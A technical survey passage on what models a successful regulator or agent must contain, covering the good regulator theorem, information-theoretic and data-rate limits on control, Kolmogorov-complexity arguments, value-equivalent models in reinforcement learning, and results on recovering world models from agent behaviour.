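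For the same reason, the theorem covers a homeostat that has found a stable setting, but not its search for one. If the disturbance is 3 and the example's agent starts with response 0, the table assigns it the false belief that the disturbance is 0 or 1. That belief rules out the bad reading that follows, so the updating rules don't constrain what the agent should believe next. Two steps later the agent reaches response 4 and the assigned belief becomes true, but only because the agent has worked through its list of responses.

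### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues tested their result on a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything or changing state. Its single internal state allows only one belief, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. That belief is consistent, because an environment that starts in the set stays in it. However complicated the environment is, the theorem still attributes a model of it to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial, since the belief never depends on anything that happens to the doorstop, and they see no need to take it seriously.

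The theorem covers a doorstop because it lets a regulator forget information, so its beliefs can be less precise than the evidence allows. If beliefs had to be as precise as the evidence allowed, the doorstop's single belief could fail whenever the environment moved into a smaller part of the regulating set. Allowing forgetting also makes the theorem general enough to cover every good regulator, but too weak to set a minimum amount of modelling. For example, if an agent in the six-disturbance game had an extra response that always gives 0, it could play that response forever while believing only that the disturbance is any number from 0 to 5.

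Their opposite example is a detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects. They describe it only informally, but we can work out a small version. Suppose there are four suspects, each of two witnesses rules out half of those remaining, and the detective arrests the last one. The good set contains every situation in which no innocent person is under arrest. While all four suspects remain, ψ assigns the detective the belief that any of them could be guilty. After the first witness, the assigned belief includes only two suspects, and after the second, only one. The attributed model matches what we would ordinarily say the detective knows about the case.

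The result depends on the goal, however. If the goal is only to avoid arresting an innocent person, a detective who stays in bed is an equally good regulator, with a model as trivial as the doorstop's. That detective fails if the good set also requires the guilty person to be in custody by Friday. The easier goal lets the detective succeed without information, as it does for the circuit breaker.

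Virgo and colleagues place many of the systems that artificial life researchers study, including Braitenberg's and Beer's, between the doorstop and the detective. These systems rely partly on their own changing states and partly on what the environment does anyway. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not conclude that designers should begin by building a model, because a model of the door would not help someone design a doorstop.

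### Beliefs that the observer assigns

One objection is that a model an observer assigns to a system is not a model the system has. The six-disturbance example partly supports this objection. The single pair of response 4 and disturbance 2 is a regulating set by itself, because the agent stays at 4 and the disturbance stays at 2. An observer who chooses that set must interpret the agent as certain that the disturbance is 2. An observer who chooses the largest regulating set interprets the same agent, in the same state, as unsure whether the disturbance is 2 or 3. The agent would behave identically in both cases, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which belief it "really" has.

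The modelled environment can also differ from the real one. If a thermostat could keep fifty different rooms within bounds, the theorem would allow fifty interpretations of it, each with a model of a different room, even if it had only ever been in one of them.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the model depends on the observer as much as on the system, but reply that the same is true of regulation. Someone has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, and which states count as good, before anyone can call the agent a regulator. A magnet's return to the centre is ordinary physics, and it counts as regulation only once Ashby declares the centre to be the goal. Virgo and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention.

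They also deny that the choice is arbitrary. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and that the patterns that make this possible are real. Whether a given set is closed depends on how the two machines behave, so an experiment can in principle test it. Nobody can interpret the faulty agent that moves on after a good reading as consistently believing what the table assigns to it.

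This reply shows that facts constrain the attributed models, but the theorem still doesn't tell a neurophysiologist or an engineer what to expect inside a successful regulator, which is what most people wanted from it. It applies to systems as different as a doorstop and a detective. Virgo and colleagues mention some ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to study every possible division into agent and environment together with every possible goal. Another is to derive the goal from biology, so that the good set contains the states in which the organism still exists. They also suggest scoring interpretations numerically so that they can be ranked, but they do not propose a score.

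## From 2000: how many bits a regulator needs

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues attributes a model to every good regulator but sets no minimum size for it. Three other results quantify what a regulator needs, each using a different measure: the bits a controller senses before a single action, the bits it receives from its sensors per time step, and the bits of description its program shares with the world.

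### What sensing adds to blind control

A blind, or open-loop, controller acts without sensing the system's current state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how much better a controller can do if it senses the state first. They gave a fuller statement of their result and a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

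Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the action. The bound is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the most entropy that any one action can remove without sensing. The information term, I(X;C), is the mutual information between the state and the action.

Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller's goal is to make it 0. If the only actions are "keep" and "flip", B is zero, because neither action turns both values into the same value. A controller that can't sense the bit therefore leaves it as random as it was. A controller that senses the bit can keep a 0 and flip a 1, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. If the controller also has an "erase" action, which sets the bit to 0 whatever its value, B rises to 1 and the controller doesn't need to sense the bit.

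Erasing a bit is like switching off the servers in an overheating hall, in that the controller can do it without measuring the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the second law of thermodynamics still requires the entropy of the controller and its surroundings to rise by at least as much as the system's entropy falls.

If a controller can only "keep" or "flip" a random bit, a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time supplies 0.919 bits of information about it. A controller that follows the sensor leaves the bit at 1 in 1% of cases, so the remaining entropy is 0.081 bits and the controller has used all the information it received. But some information doesn't help the controller. If the bit is 1 only 10% of the time and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the sensor supplies 0.21 bits. When it reads 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping gains nothing. When it reads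 0, the controller should keep the bit. The best possible controller therefore ends up with a 1 in 10% of cases, with or without the sensor.

The 2004 proof goes as follows:

1. Group all the cases by the action the controller takes. Within a group the action is always the same, so the controller behaves like a blind one that starts from the states in that group.
2. No blind action removes more than B bits, so H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.
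3. Not knowing which action the controller took cannot make the outcome more certain, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B, which equals I(X;C) + B.

Since the groups in step 1 can contain any mixture of states, B has to be the best blind result over all starting distributions. For a particular starting distribution, one sensed bit can therefore improve on the blind result by more than one bit. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. One action sends states 0 and 1 to 0, state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. The other sends states 2 and 3 to 0, state 0 to 1 and state 1 to 2. A blind controller can remove only half a bit. A controller that senses which half the state is in can always reach 0, which removes two bits, so the one sensed bit improves the result by 1.5 bits.

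The bound still holds, because the first action removes a full bit when the state is known to be 0 or 1, so B is 1 and the limit is two bits. In their 2000 abstract, Touchette and Lloyd summarize the bound more simply, saying that each sensed bit removes at most one bit more than control without it. That is true only if "without it" means the best blind result from any start.

When no action can merge states, B is zero and the bound matches the mutual-information form of Ashby's law, with the initial state in place of the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd's version also covers actions with random effects and accounts for actions that merge states, which Ashby had handled with a separate buffering term.

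The bound also applies to continuous quantities. Suppose the inlet temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8-degree range, and a thermometer reports it in 1-degree steps. Each reading carries three bits. If the controller shifts the temperature by the difference between the target and the middle of the reported step, the result varies over only 1 degree, so the controller has removed three bits of uncertainty.

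Random sensor noise makes it harder to use all the information. Suppose the deviation and the noise both follow bell curves with the same variance, so that the reading carries half a bit. Subtracting the whole reading leaves the variance unchanged, because it replaces the deviation with an equally large sensor error. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, which removes half a bit of uncertainty, as much as the reading carries. Touchette and Lloyd found that the best fraction to subtract is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the deviation and N that of the noise. To use every bit, the designer has to know how noisy the sensor is.

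Both *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describe the theorem as covering a single action. The 2021 paper adds that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. For ongoing control, Touchette and Lloyd propose a version in rates, which counts only the controller's new information. A controller that has monitored a hall for an hour already has a lot of information about it, and counting that information again at every step would overstate how much it senses.

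The paper's main application was to a chaotic system, x(t+1) = r·x(t)·[1 − x(t)], with r = 3.7825. The system has a resting point near 0.7355, but any small deviation from it grows. In simulation, a controller began making small adjustments to r at step 50 and held x close to the resting point. When it was switched off at step 150, the instability returned at once. Every action available to the controller spreads nearby states apart, so B is negative, and uncertainty grows under any blind controller. Near the resting point, each step multiplies a deviation by about 1.78, so uncertainty grows by log₂ 1.78 = 0.83 bits per step. The controller must sense at least 0.83 bits per step to keep the uncertainty constant.

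### Bits per step for an unstable plant

Control theorists have an exact result of this kind for linear systems, known as the data-rate theorem. A linear system has modes, which are patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per step if nobody intervenes. (The factors are the eigenvalues of the system's matrix.) A mode is unstable if the magnitude of its factor exceeds 1. To keep the system bounded, the data rate R from sensor to controller, in bits per step, must satisfy

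R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the factors λᵢ of the unstable modes only. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), earlier work had established the result for a single variable, Tatikonda and Mitter generalized it to many, and Nair and Evans extended it to unbounded noise. Both pairs published in 2004.

The one-variable case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a deviation doubles at every step and is known only to lie in an interval of width L. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval contains it. The controller then acts to bring the middle of that part to zero, while the plant doubles the part's width. The new interval has width 2L/2ᴿ, so it shrinks only if R is greater than log₂ 2, which is one bit per step. With two bits per step, the interval halves each time.

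If noise also adds w to the width at every step, two bits per step hold the interval at 2w. With one bit, the interval grows by w every step without limit, so the rate has to exceed the threshold, not just equal it.

A system with three modes, whose factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.8, has a threshold of log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits per step. The third mode adds nothing because its deviations fade by themselves. In the two unstable directions, the area that contains the possible states triples at each step, so the messages must on average distinguish more than three cases. Two bits per step are enough. Over ten steps, the sensor can use 12 of its 20 bits for the first mode and 8 for the second. The system's dynamics then multiply the uncertainty in the first mode by 2¹⁰, while the messages divide it by 2¹². In the second mode, the dynamics multiply the uncertainty by 58 and the messages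 divide it by 256.

Adding a thousand modes with factors of 0.8 would leave the threshold at 1.585. The number of bits the controller needs depends on the plant's instability, not on the size of the world. For example, when a thin, metre-long stick is balanced on its end, a small tilt grows about 46-fold in a second. Keeping the stick upright therefore takes more than 5.5 bits per second, however crowded the room is. An 18 cm pencil falls faster and takes more than 13 bits per second.

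"Bounded" is a weak goal, however. In the server-hall example with x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + d, the only factor is 0.9, which is below 1, so the theorem requires no sensing at all. But if the disturbance can take any value from −1 to 1 at each step, a blind controller can let the temperature drift almost 10 degrees from its target. That is bounded, but the service agreement allows only 4.5 degrees either way. One bit per step is enough to meet the agreement. If the sensor reports only whether the air is above or below the target, and the controller pushes by 0.82 degrees in the opposite direction, the deviation settles within about 1.8 degrees. So the theorem gives the number of bits needed to prevent a runaway, and a tighter goal set can require more.

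The theorem also leaves out the memory and knowledge of the plant needed to use the bits. In the interval method, the sensor and the controller must both remember the current interval and multiply it by the plant's growth factor at each step. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, Elia and Mitter studied how coarse a sensor can be when there is no noise. By one measure, the coarsest sensor that still works has logarithmic steps, which widen with distance from the target. The cooling agent could therefore use a thermometer that is precise near 22.5 °C and less precise farther away.

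The assumptions about noise determine what "bounded" means. Tatikonda and Mitter assumed noise with a fixed maximum size. Nair and Evans allowed noise of any size in both the plant and the measurements. No controller can guarantee that the deviation stays within fixed limits under such noise, so they proved instead that the same rate is necessary and sufficient to keep the deviation's mean square bounded. Their proof of necessity applies to sensors that send a fixed number of bits at every step.

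These results assume that messages arrive intact. Suppose the deviation doubles at every step and each message reports it exactly, but 30% of messages get lost at random. During k losses in a row, an error grows by a factor of 2ᵏ, so its square grows by 4ᵏ. The chance of such a run is 0.3ᵏ, and multiplying the two gives 1.2ᵏ. Because this grows with k, long runs of losses make the mean squared error infinite, even though each message that arrives carries far more than the one bit the plant requires. If only 20% of messages got lost, the product would be 0.8ᵏ and the mean squared error would stay bounded.

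An average number of bits is therefore not enough when the channel is unreliable. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces it with "anytime capacity", the rate at which a channel can deliver bits whose chance of error keeps falling fast enough over time. The paper assumes bounded noise in the plant and shows that each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

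The designer does not always have to know how fast the plant will grow. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a time-varying strategy that uses a finite number of bits per step to stabilize a plant whose growth factor varies at random with no upper limit.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from any start are fundamentally different problems for a nonlinear system, whereas similar methods and the same threshold cover all three for a linear one. For holding the state near a point, Nair and colleagues proved that the nonlinear threshold is the same sum of logarithms, calculated from the system's linear approximation at the resting point. In the chaotic example above, that is 0.83 bits per step.

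### Description shared with the world

Ruffini's paper on inexact regulation, discussed earlier, counts bits in a third way. It uses K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence x. A record of a thousand coin tosses usually needs a program of about a thousand bits, while a thousand zeros need only a few if the program is given the record's length. Ruffini chose K because it applies to a single record, whereas entropy requires a probability for every possible record.

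Suppose we record every minute whether the server hall's inlet air is too hot, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Without a regulator, the record is an irregular string y of a thousand ones and zeros. With the regulator on, it is a string x of a thousand zeros. The gap Δ = K(y) − K(x) is about 1,000 bits. M, the information shared by the world W and the regulator R, is the number of bits by which knowing R's program shortens the shortest description of W. Ruffini counts a regulator as having a model whenever M is above zero. He argues that even a simple on-off thermostat qualifies, because its design reflects facts such as that heating warms a room.

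His bound follows in four steps, each accurate up to a constant:

1. Give each program of length L a prior weight of 2^(−L). Once we have seen the output x, a program that prints x has a probability of about 2^(K(x) − L).
2. The world and the regulator together form a program that prints x. Its shortest description has length K(W) + K(R) − M.
3. With the regulator off, the world prints y by itself, so K(W) is at least K(y).
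4. The probability of the pair is therefore at most a constant times 2^(K(x) − K(y) − K(R) + M), which is no more than the same constant times 2^(M − Δ).

This limits the probability of each particular pair of world and regulator. Ruffini then infers that, across all poorly matched pairs, the probability of M falling k or more bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2^(−k). That bound would justify the claim that a successful regulator very probably contains a model, but it does not follow from the limit on each pair, because many individually improbable pairs can have a high total probability.

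The log provides a counterexample. Suppose the regulator cuts the power at the start. For each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible logs, imagine a hall that would produce that log with the power on and a thousand zeros with the power off. Almost all of these logs are incompressible, so describing such a hall takes about 1,000 bits, and its probability is 2^(−1000) up to a constant factor. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such halls, so their total probability does not shrink as the log gets longer. The program that cuts the power is very short, so none of these halls can share more than a few bits with it. By Ruffini's inference, the probability of so little sharing should be close to 2^(−1000). The inference is therefore false in this form, and a better proof could not fix it.

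A claim in the paper's appendix has the same flaw. Ruffini states that the total probability of all programs of length K(x) + k halves with each extra bit. Each program's probability does halve, but by his own count the number of programs that print x can double with each bit, which would cancel the halving. The version Ruffini published in the journal *Entropy* in February 2026 repeats the claim about M.

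The argument still supports a comparison between particular explanations, each a pair made up of a world and a regulator. If two pairs both account for the output, and the separate descriptions of their worlds and regulators are equally long, the pair whose world and regulator share one more bit of information is about twice as probable.

A stronger conclusion holds if the world can be worked out from the regulator and the output together. The output would then have to contain all the information about the world that the regulator lacks, so K(x) could not be much less than K(W) − M. Since K(y) is at most about K(W), Δ could exceed M only by small error terms, and a regulator with a gap of 1,000 bits would have to share at least about 1,000 bits with its world. This matches Touchette and Lloyd's bound when B is zero. It does not apply to the power switch, which makes different worlds end in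 the same state. "Erase" needs no sensing for the same reason.

Ruffini also describes a regulator as behaving as if it had the goal of making K(x) as small as possible and a planner that pursues that goal. He calls this a way of representing the regulator, not a claim about its mechanism. He also admits that any deterministic regulator trivially has such a planner, so the power switch has one too.

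### Measuring the gap in practice

No algorithm can compute K for every sequence, so nobody can measure Δ directly. Ruffini suggests compressing both records with an ordinary program such as gzip and comparing the sizes. Each compressed size is an upper limit on K, apart from a constant for the decompression program, but the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than Δ. Suppose the unregulated log matched the first million binary digits of π and the regulated log were constant. Gzip could not compress those digits, so the compressed sizes would differ by about a million bits. The true gap would be tiny, because a short program can print the digits.

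We would also learn little from a single run, even if we could compute K exactly. Ruffini gives the example of a world that calculates some quantity u and then prints u multiplied by the regulator's output. If the regulator outputs 0, the record contains only zeros. We learn roughly that the world's last step is to multiply by the regulator's output, but the calculation of u could be arbitrarily complicated, and the regulator need not reflect any of it. In his appendix, Ruffini calls compressibility in a single episode "non-diagnostic". He offered the probability argument to get around this problem, so without the claim about M the problem remains.

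Another of his results does help to rule out luck. Suppose that, in a given world, every sequence of regulator outputs leads to a different record, and that a regulator picks its sequence at random, with no information about the world. The chance that the record's complexity is at least Δ bits below its full length is at most 2^(1 − Δ), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. A regulator that repeatedly produces records this simple is probably not guessing, provided the world has no power switch or similar shortcut that makes many sequences end in the same record.

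Ruffini recommends running experiments in pairs, with the regulator on and off, and repeating them many times with the same compressor. He also recommends comparing the regulator with trivial ones, such as one that always outputs zero and one that acts at random. A regulator that cuts the power would be a useful addition, because it can produce a large gap between the paired runs while sharing almost no information with the world.

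## From 2021: modelling before the goal is known

Every bound so far assumes that the goal is already fixed. Ashby made this a condition of the whole subject, writing that the essential variables and their acceptable states "must be given before all else". A cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet, so nobody can judge how well an animal regulates without knowing which it needs. Conant and Ashby also started from a given set of "good" events, such as the acceptable events at an airport, before they switched to entropy.

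The bounds need this condition because the goal determines which differences matter. Without a goal, nobody can work out how many responses the law of requisite variety requires, or which loads the cooling agent may treat alike. Similarly, a controller that regulates only temperature needs no internal copy of a cycle that affects only humidity.

A regulator may have to observe its surroundings before it has a goal. It may have a list of possible goals without knowing which one it will be given, as when the cooling agent knows that tomorrow's instruction will be to save either electricity or water. An operator may also revise the goal while the system runs, perhaps by tightening the temperature limit at noon. Or nobody may be able to list the possible goals, as when neighbours start to complain about fan noise that the hall's designers never considered.

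### A memory that has to serve a later goal

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* ends with a theorem about a regulator that learns its goal only after observing the system. The regulator first makes an observation X, which carries information about the system's state S. It can keep only a memory M computed from X. A second signal, Y, then determines the "game", meaning how the regulator's response and the system's state lead to an outcome. The regulator chooses its response using only M and Y. For the cooling agent, X might be the evening's readings, M what it stores overnight, and Y the morning's instruction.

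The theorem says that M must be equivalent to the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state of the system given the observation. It has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- It has to store information from the first observation until the decision.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps no more than the best decisions require.
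- The family of games is rich enough. Whenever two observations imply different posteriors, the best response differs in at least one game.

The proof compares any two observations.

1. Suppose they imply the same posterior. Every game then poses the same problem after either observation and has the same best response. Storing them separately would waste memory, so the smallest memory merges them.
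2. Suppose they imply different posteriors. In some game they then need different responses. A regulator that had merged them would respond to both in the same way and do worse than it could after at least one of them, so the memory must keep them apart.

Wentworth assumes there is only one optimal strategy, but says the conclusion still holds without this assumption. This is true only if the richness condition means that in some game the two observations have no best response in common. Otherwise a regulator could merge them and play the shared response.

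Only the first step assumes that storage is limited. A regulator with plenty of space could save its raw readings and work out the probabilities when the goal arrives. Its memory would be larger than necessary, but the regulator would still make every distinction between observations that the second step requires. The lower limit on memory therefore holds even when storage is unlimited, but the claim that the memory is only a posterior does not.

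The set-up resembles machine learning, where a neural network's weights first store some of the information in the training data and a user's request comes later. But real networks are neither optimal nor as small as possible, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

### Three bits

Suppose tomorrow's load will be heavy or light, the weather warm or cool, and electricity cheap or expensive, with all three independent and each outcome equally likely. The cooling agent learns these three bits in the evening and cannot check them again. In the morning, it receives a goal that specifies one of the bits, and it makes a yes-or-no choice that succeeds only if it matches that bit.

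If the goal is always the load, the agent needs two memory states, or 1 bit. If the goal may be any of the three, the agent must distinguish all eight possible observations, because any two differ in at least one bit and require different choices when that bit is the goal. It therefore needs eight memory states, or 3 bits, even though it will use only one bit on any given morning. If the goal may be the load or the weather but never the price, the agent can drop the price and store 2 bits.

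These figures assume that the agent never fails. Suppose instead that the three goals are equally likely and the agent has only 1 bit of memory. If it stores the load, it succeeds 67% of the time, because it has to guess when the goal names something else. It does better if it stores the majority value of the three bits. Each bit agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so the agent succeeds that often, which is the best possible with 1 bit. An engineer who inspected this agent's memory would not find the load, the weather or the price stored there individually.

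With 2 bits of memory, the best success rate is 83%. To get above 96%, the agent needs all eight states, because merging even two observations causes at least one failure in 24. The agent must therefore store everything even when some failures are allowed, if the allowed failure rate is low enough.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for agents that see only part of their environment. The agent's goals are bets on whether some future test will succeed, and its regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible. An agent whose memory merges histories that imply different predictions must incur some regret when the available bets distinguish between those histories, so an agent with low average regret must keep them separate in memory.

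### How rich the list of goals has to be

The agent in the three-bit example has perfect readings, so its posterior identifies the state. With imperfect readings, the posterior consists of probabilities, and for many lists of goals, an agent has no reason to store those probabilities exactly.

Suppose the evening forecast sometimes gives a 90% chance of a heavy load and sometimes 60%. If the goal is to match the load, the agent should choose "heavy" in both cases, so one memory state is enough. Now add a goal where opening a second hall gains 1 if the load is heavy and loses 3 if it is light. Opening the hall is worthwhile only when the chance of a heavy load exceeds 75%, so the agent has to distinguish the two forecasts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* finds more generally that an observer cannot usually recover an agent's predictions from fair bets alone, but can do so from bets on the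 same test at several thresholds.

Goals about single bits can also fail to test how the bits are related. Suppose one fault report means that exactly one of two pumps has failed, with either equally likely, and another means that both or neither have failed, also with equal probability. Each pump has a 50% chance of having failed under either report, so the difference between the reports doesn't matter for a goal about one particular pump. It does matter for a goal that requires at least one working pump, because the first report guarantees one, while the second leaves a 50% chance that there is none.

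If the list of goals is known, a designer can therefore calculate the minimum memory without assuming that the list is rich. Each goal divides the observations into groups that can share a response, as in the partition reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem. If each observation has a single best response under each goal, the memory must distinguish any two observations that at least one goal separates. Adding a goal can increase the number of groups but never reduce it, so the minimum for the whole list is usually higher than for any single goal on it. If the list is rich enough, the agent needs the full posterior.

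An engineer can know the size of the memory without knowing the probabilities it represents. Two memory states might represent 90% and 60% in one hall, and 80% and 30% in another. To tell these cases apart, the engineer would also need to know how the agent acts on each state under different goals.

### Models that need only some values right

Wentworth's theorem is about what a regulator knows of the present state. A similar question arises for world models, which predict the results of actions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should predict only the changes in its environment that affect its planning.

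Their definition uses a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives each state a value. Planning methods repeatedly compute the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, r the reward and γ a discount factor below 1. A model is value equivalent to the world for a chosen set of policies and functions if it gives the same result as the world for every policy and function in the set.

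Suppose the air in a hall will stay at 25 °C under the current fan setting, but a faulty model predicts 22 or 28 °C with equal probability. If the only function is the temperature itself, the model is adequate, because its average prediction is also 25 °C. If we add a function that equals 1 at or below 27 °C and 0 above it, the model is no longer adequate, because the function's true expected value is 1 but the model gives ½.

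Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models can only shrink as the designer adds policies and functions, and they bound its size. A hall with 10 states and four actions has 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 free numbers in its transition probabilities. With m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − mk)

of these numbers remain free, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With four policies, one function can leave all 360 free, five can leave up to 200, and ten leave none, so only the true model remains. With just two policies, even ten functions can leave up to 200 free, because two policies cannot reveal the effects of all four actions. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones excludes nothing new.

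The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers a single fixed reward and requires only that a model give each policy its correct long-run value. Even when this requirement covers every possible policy, many models usually meet it, and a plan that is optimal in any of those models is also optimal in the world. If some feature of the environment never affects these values, such as the background of an image, the model can be wrong about it and still meet the requirement. Such a feature is like the bit that cannot appear in any goal.

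The guarantee applies only to the reward the designer chose. If the colour of the warning lights has never affected the reward, the model's predictions about the lights may be nonsense. In that case, an agent that plans with the model will fail when a new goal depends on the lights. But if the designer prepares for every goal by choosing the model that best fits the observed changes, that model may be inadequate for the known goals. The 2020 paper proves that this can happen when the designer can choose only from a limited class of models, even if another model in the class is adequate.

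### How many goals fix the model

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extend this work by asking how many goals are enough to leave only the true model. They study agents that store the long-run value of each action under each goal. (Richens and colleagues work from an agent's choices instead.) The answer depends on how unpredictable the environment is:

- If every action has one definite result and the number of states is finite, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function.
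- If an action can lead to any state at random, as many goals as there are states are enough, again for almost every choice of rewards.
- If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when an observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 when the observer doesn't.

In a hall with 100 temperature levels, where each action can change the temperature by at most one level, two goals would therefore be enough instead of 100. Using many policies and discount factors does not generally make up for having only one goal. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct random environments that cannot be identified in this way from a single reward.

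The result for one goal is consistent with the finding that many models suit a single reward, because it holds for "almost every" reward function, not all of them. A reward function picked at random gives every state a slightly different value, so you can tell where an action leads from its exact value. Ordinary rewards often give several states the same value. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. A reward for staying within the service agreement is likewise the same for many temperatures.

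Adding small random amounts to such a reward would make the values differ, but recovering the model would then require the agent to know those values very precisely. If its errors reach half the smallest difference between the states' values, no recovery method can be guaranteed to work. The agent doesn't need such precision to act well, because it only has to rank its actions correctly. The theorem therefore describes how much accurate values reveal and sets no minimum on what a successful agent must model.

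### Goals revised while the system runs

Ashby did consider changing targets. He imagined a controller, C, that tells the regulator which outcome to produce. If the regulator can produce any outcome despite the disturbances, as in his first three-row table, C can order any sequence of outcomes and get it. The orders then add to the information the regulator has to handle.

In one of his exercises, C sends orders at 20 bits per second, and disturbances would make the outcome vary by 2 bits per second if the regulator did nothing. The regulator must receive at least 20 bits per second from C and 2 from the source of disturbances, and its responses must carry at least 22. The law of requisite variety therefore still holds, with changes of goal as another source of variety. For the cooling agent, one new target an hour, chosen from eight equally likely ones, adds only 3 bits an hour.

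A moving target can also be treated as fixed if it is described in different terms. Ashby gave the example of a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The light turns through many angles relative to the ground, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

Memory is a harder problem, because a regulator may already have discarded what a new goal requires. If the agent in the three-bit example has stored only the load, and the operator changes the goal to the weather at midnight, the agent can only guess. To succeed after every possible revision, it has to store everything a later goal might require, so the minimum is the same as for a known list of goals. But if it can read the weather again after the change, it needs to store only what it can't observe later. A designer can take another temperature reading at any time, but can't go back and record the sounds a pump made before it failed.

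The operator may also change the goal without announcing it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer their task or environment from their own experience, so they must hold any information about it in memory. If the cooling agent has to work out from its successes and failures which of the three bits is the goal, it must store the answer as well as the bits. With three equally likely goals, this adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

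Earlier goals can also be evidence about the world. If an operator tells the cooling agent to prepare for heat, the operator has probably seen a forecast. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses an agent that knows how an adversary chooses its goals and updates its estimate of the environment on the goals as well as on what it observes. For agents without a memory of goals, the paper proves a lower bound. Suppose there are K episodes, M starting states and Y possible next states, and each episode pays between 0 and 1. If Y is at least 600 ln(3K) and K is at least MY, some adversary can force an expected total regret of at least

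√(MYK/6000).

With a million episodes, 10 starting states and 9,000 next states, the bound is about 3,900 in total, or an average of 0.4% of the maximum payoff per episode. The average loss it guarantees shrinks with more episodes, because the total grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound still holds when an adversary sets the goals, but in this example it would rarely matter to an engineer.

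### Goals nobody can list

Without a list of goals, a designer cannot check Wentworth's richness condition or identify the bits an agent may safely drop. But any goal the designer knows to be possible still sets a minimum for the agent's memory, and unknown goals can only raise that minimum.

The memory an agent needs also has an upper limit if every future goal will concern a known set of states. In the three-bit example there are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no questions about the eight states, and an agent that stores 3 bits can answer all of them. The memory needed depends on the number of distinctions goals can use, which may be much smaller than the number of goals.

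A similar limit exists for learning a world model. *World Action Planner* (2026) restates a theorem that Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 about an agent that explores without rewards, estimates where each action leads and only then learns its goals. With high probability, its estimate is good enough to plan for every reward function at once. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of exploration episodes, and does not depend on the number of goals.

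Such generality requires a lot of exploration. The guarantee becomes informative only after roughly H³ × |S|² × |A| episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 10 steps, 100 states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. A designer who knew that most of the states would never matter could merge them and need far fewer episodes.

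An agent may also be ready for goals it wasn't trained on. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then extracted a world model from the values the agents had learned. Plans made with that model were nearly optimal for reaching a particular velocity, although all the training goals were positions. This is encouraging, but the arm moves without randomness, the agents could see its full state, and that state already included velocity.

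The upper limits fail when a new goal depends on something outside the agreed description of the world. An agent with a perfect model of temperature and humidity cannot keep fan noise below a limit if nobody included noise among its states. Adding noise would solve that problem, but the next goal might concern vibration or the bacteria in the cooling water. If a memory discards any difference between states, someone can construct a goal that depends on that difference. If nobody can list the goals or the distinctions they might involve, no finite amount of modelling is guaranteed to be enough, and a designer can calculate a minimum only from the goals already known. Ashby's condition therefore still holds in a weaker form. A designer can leave the goal open, but cannot guarantee that a regulator is ready for it until someone decides which features of the world a goal may refer to.

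## From 2024: world models recovered from an agent's behaviour

Wentworth's theorem does not establish what an agent has to know about causes and consequences. Two later theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind address this question. Both proofs are based on what the agent would do in many hypothetical situations. If an observer can calculate how the environment works from this behaviour alone, then the agent must contain that information in some form, whatever its design or training.

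### Agents that survive changes in their environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes one decision in an environment of linked variables. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must then decide well without practice. They proved that an agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable.

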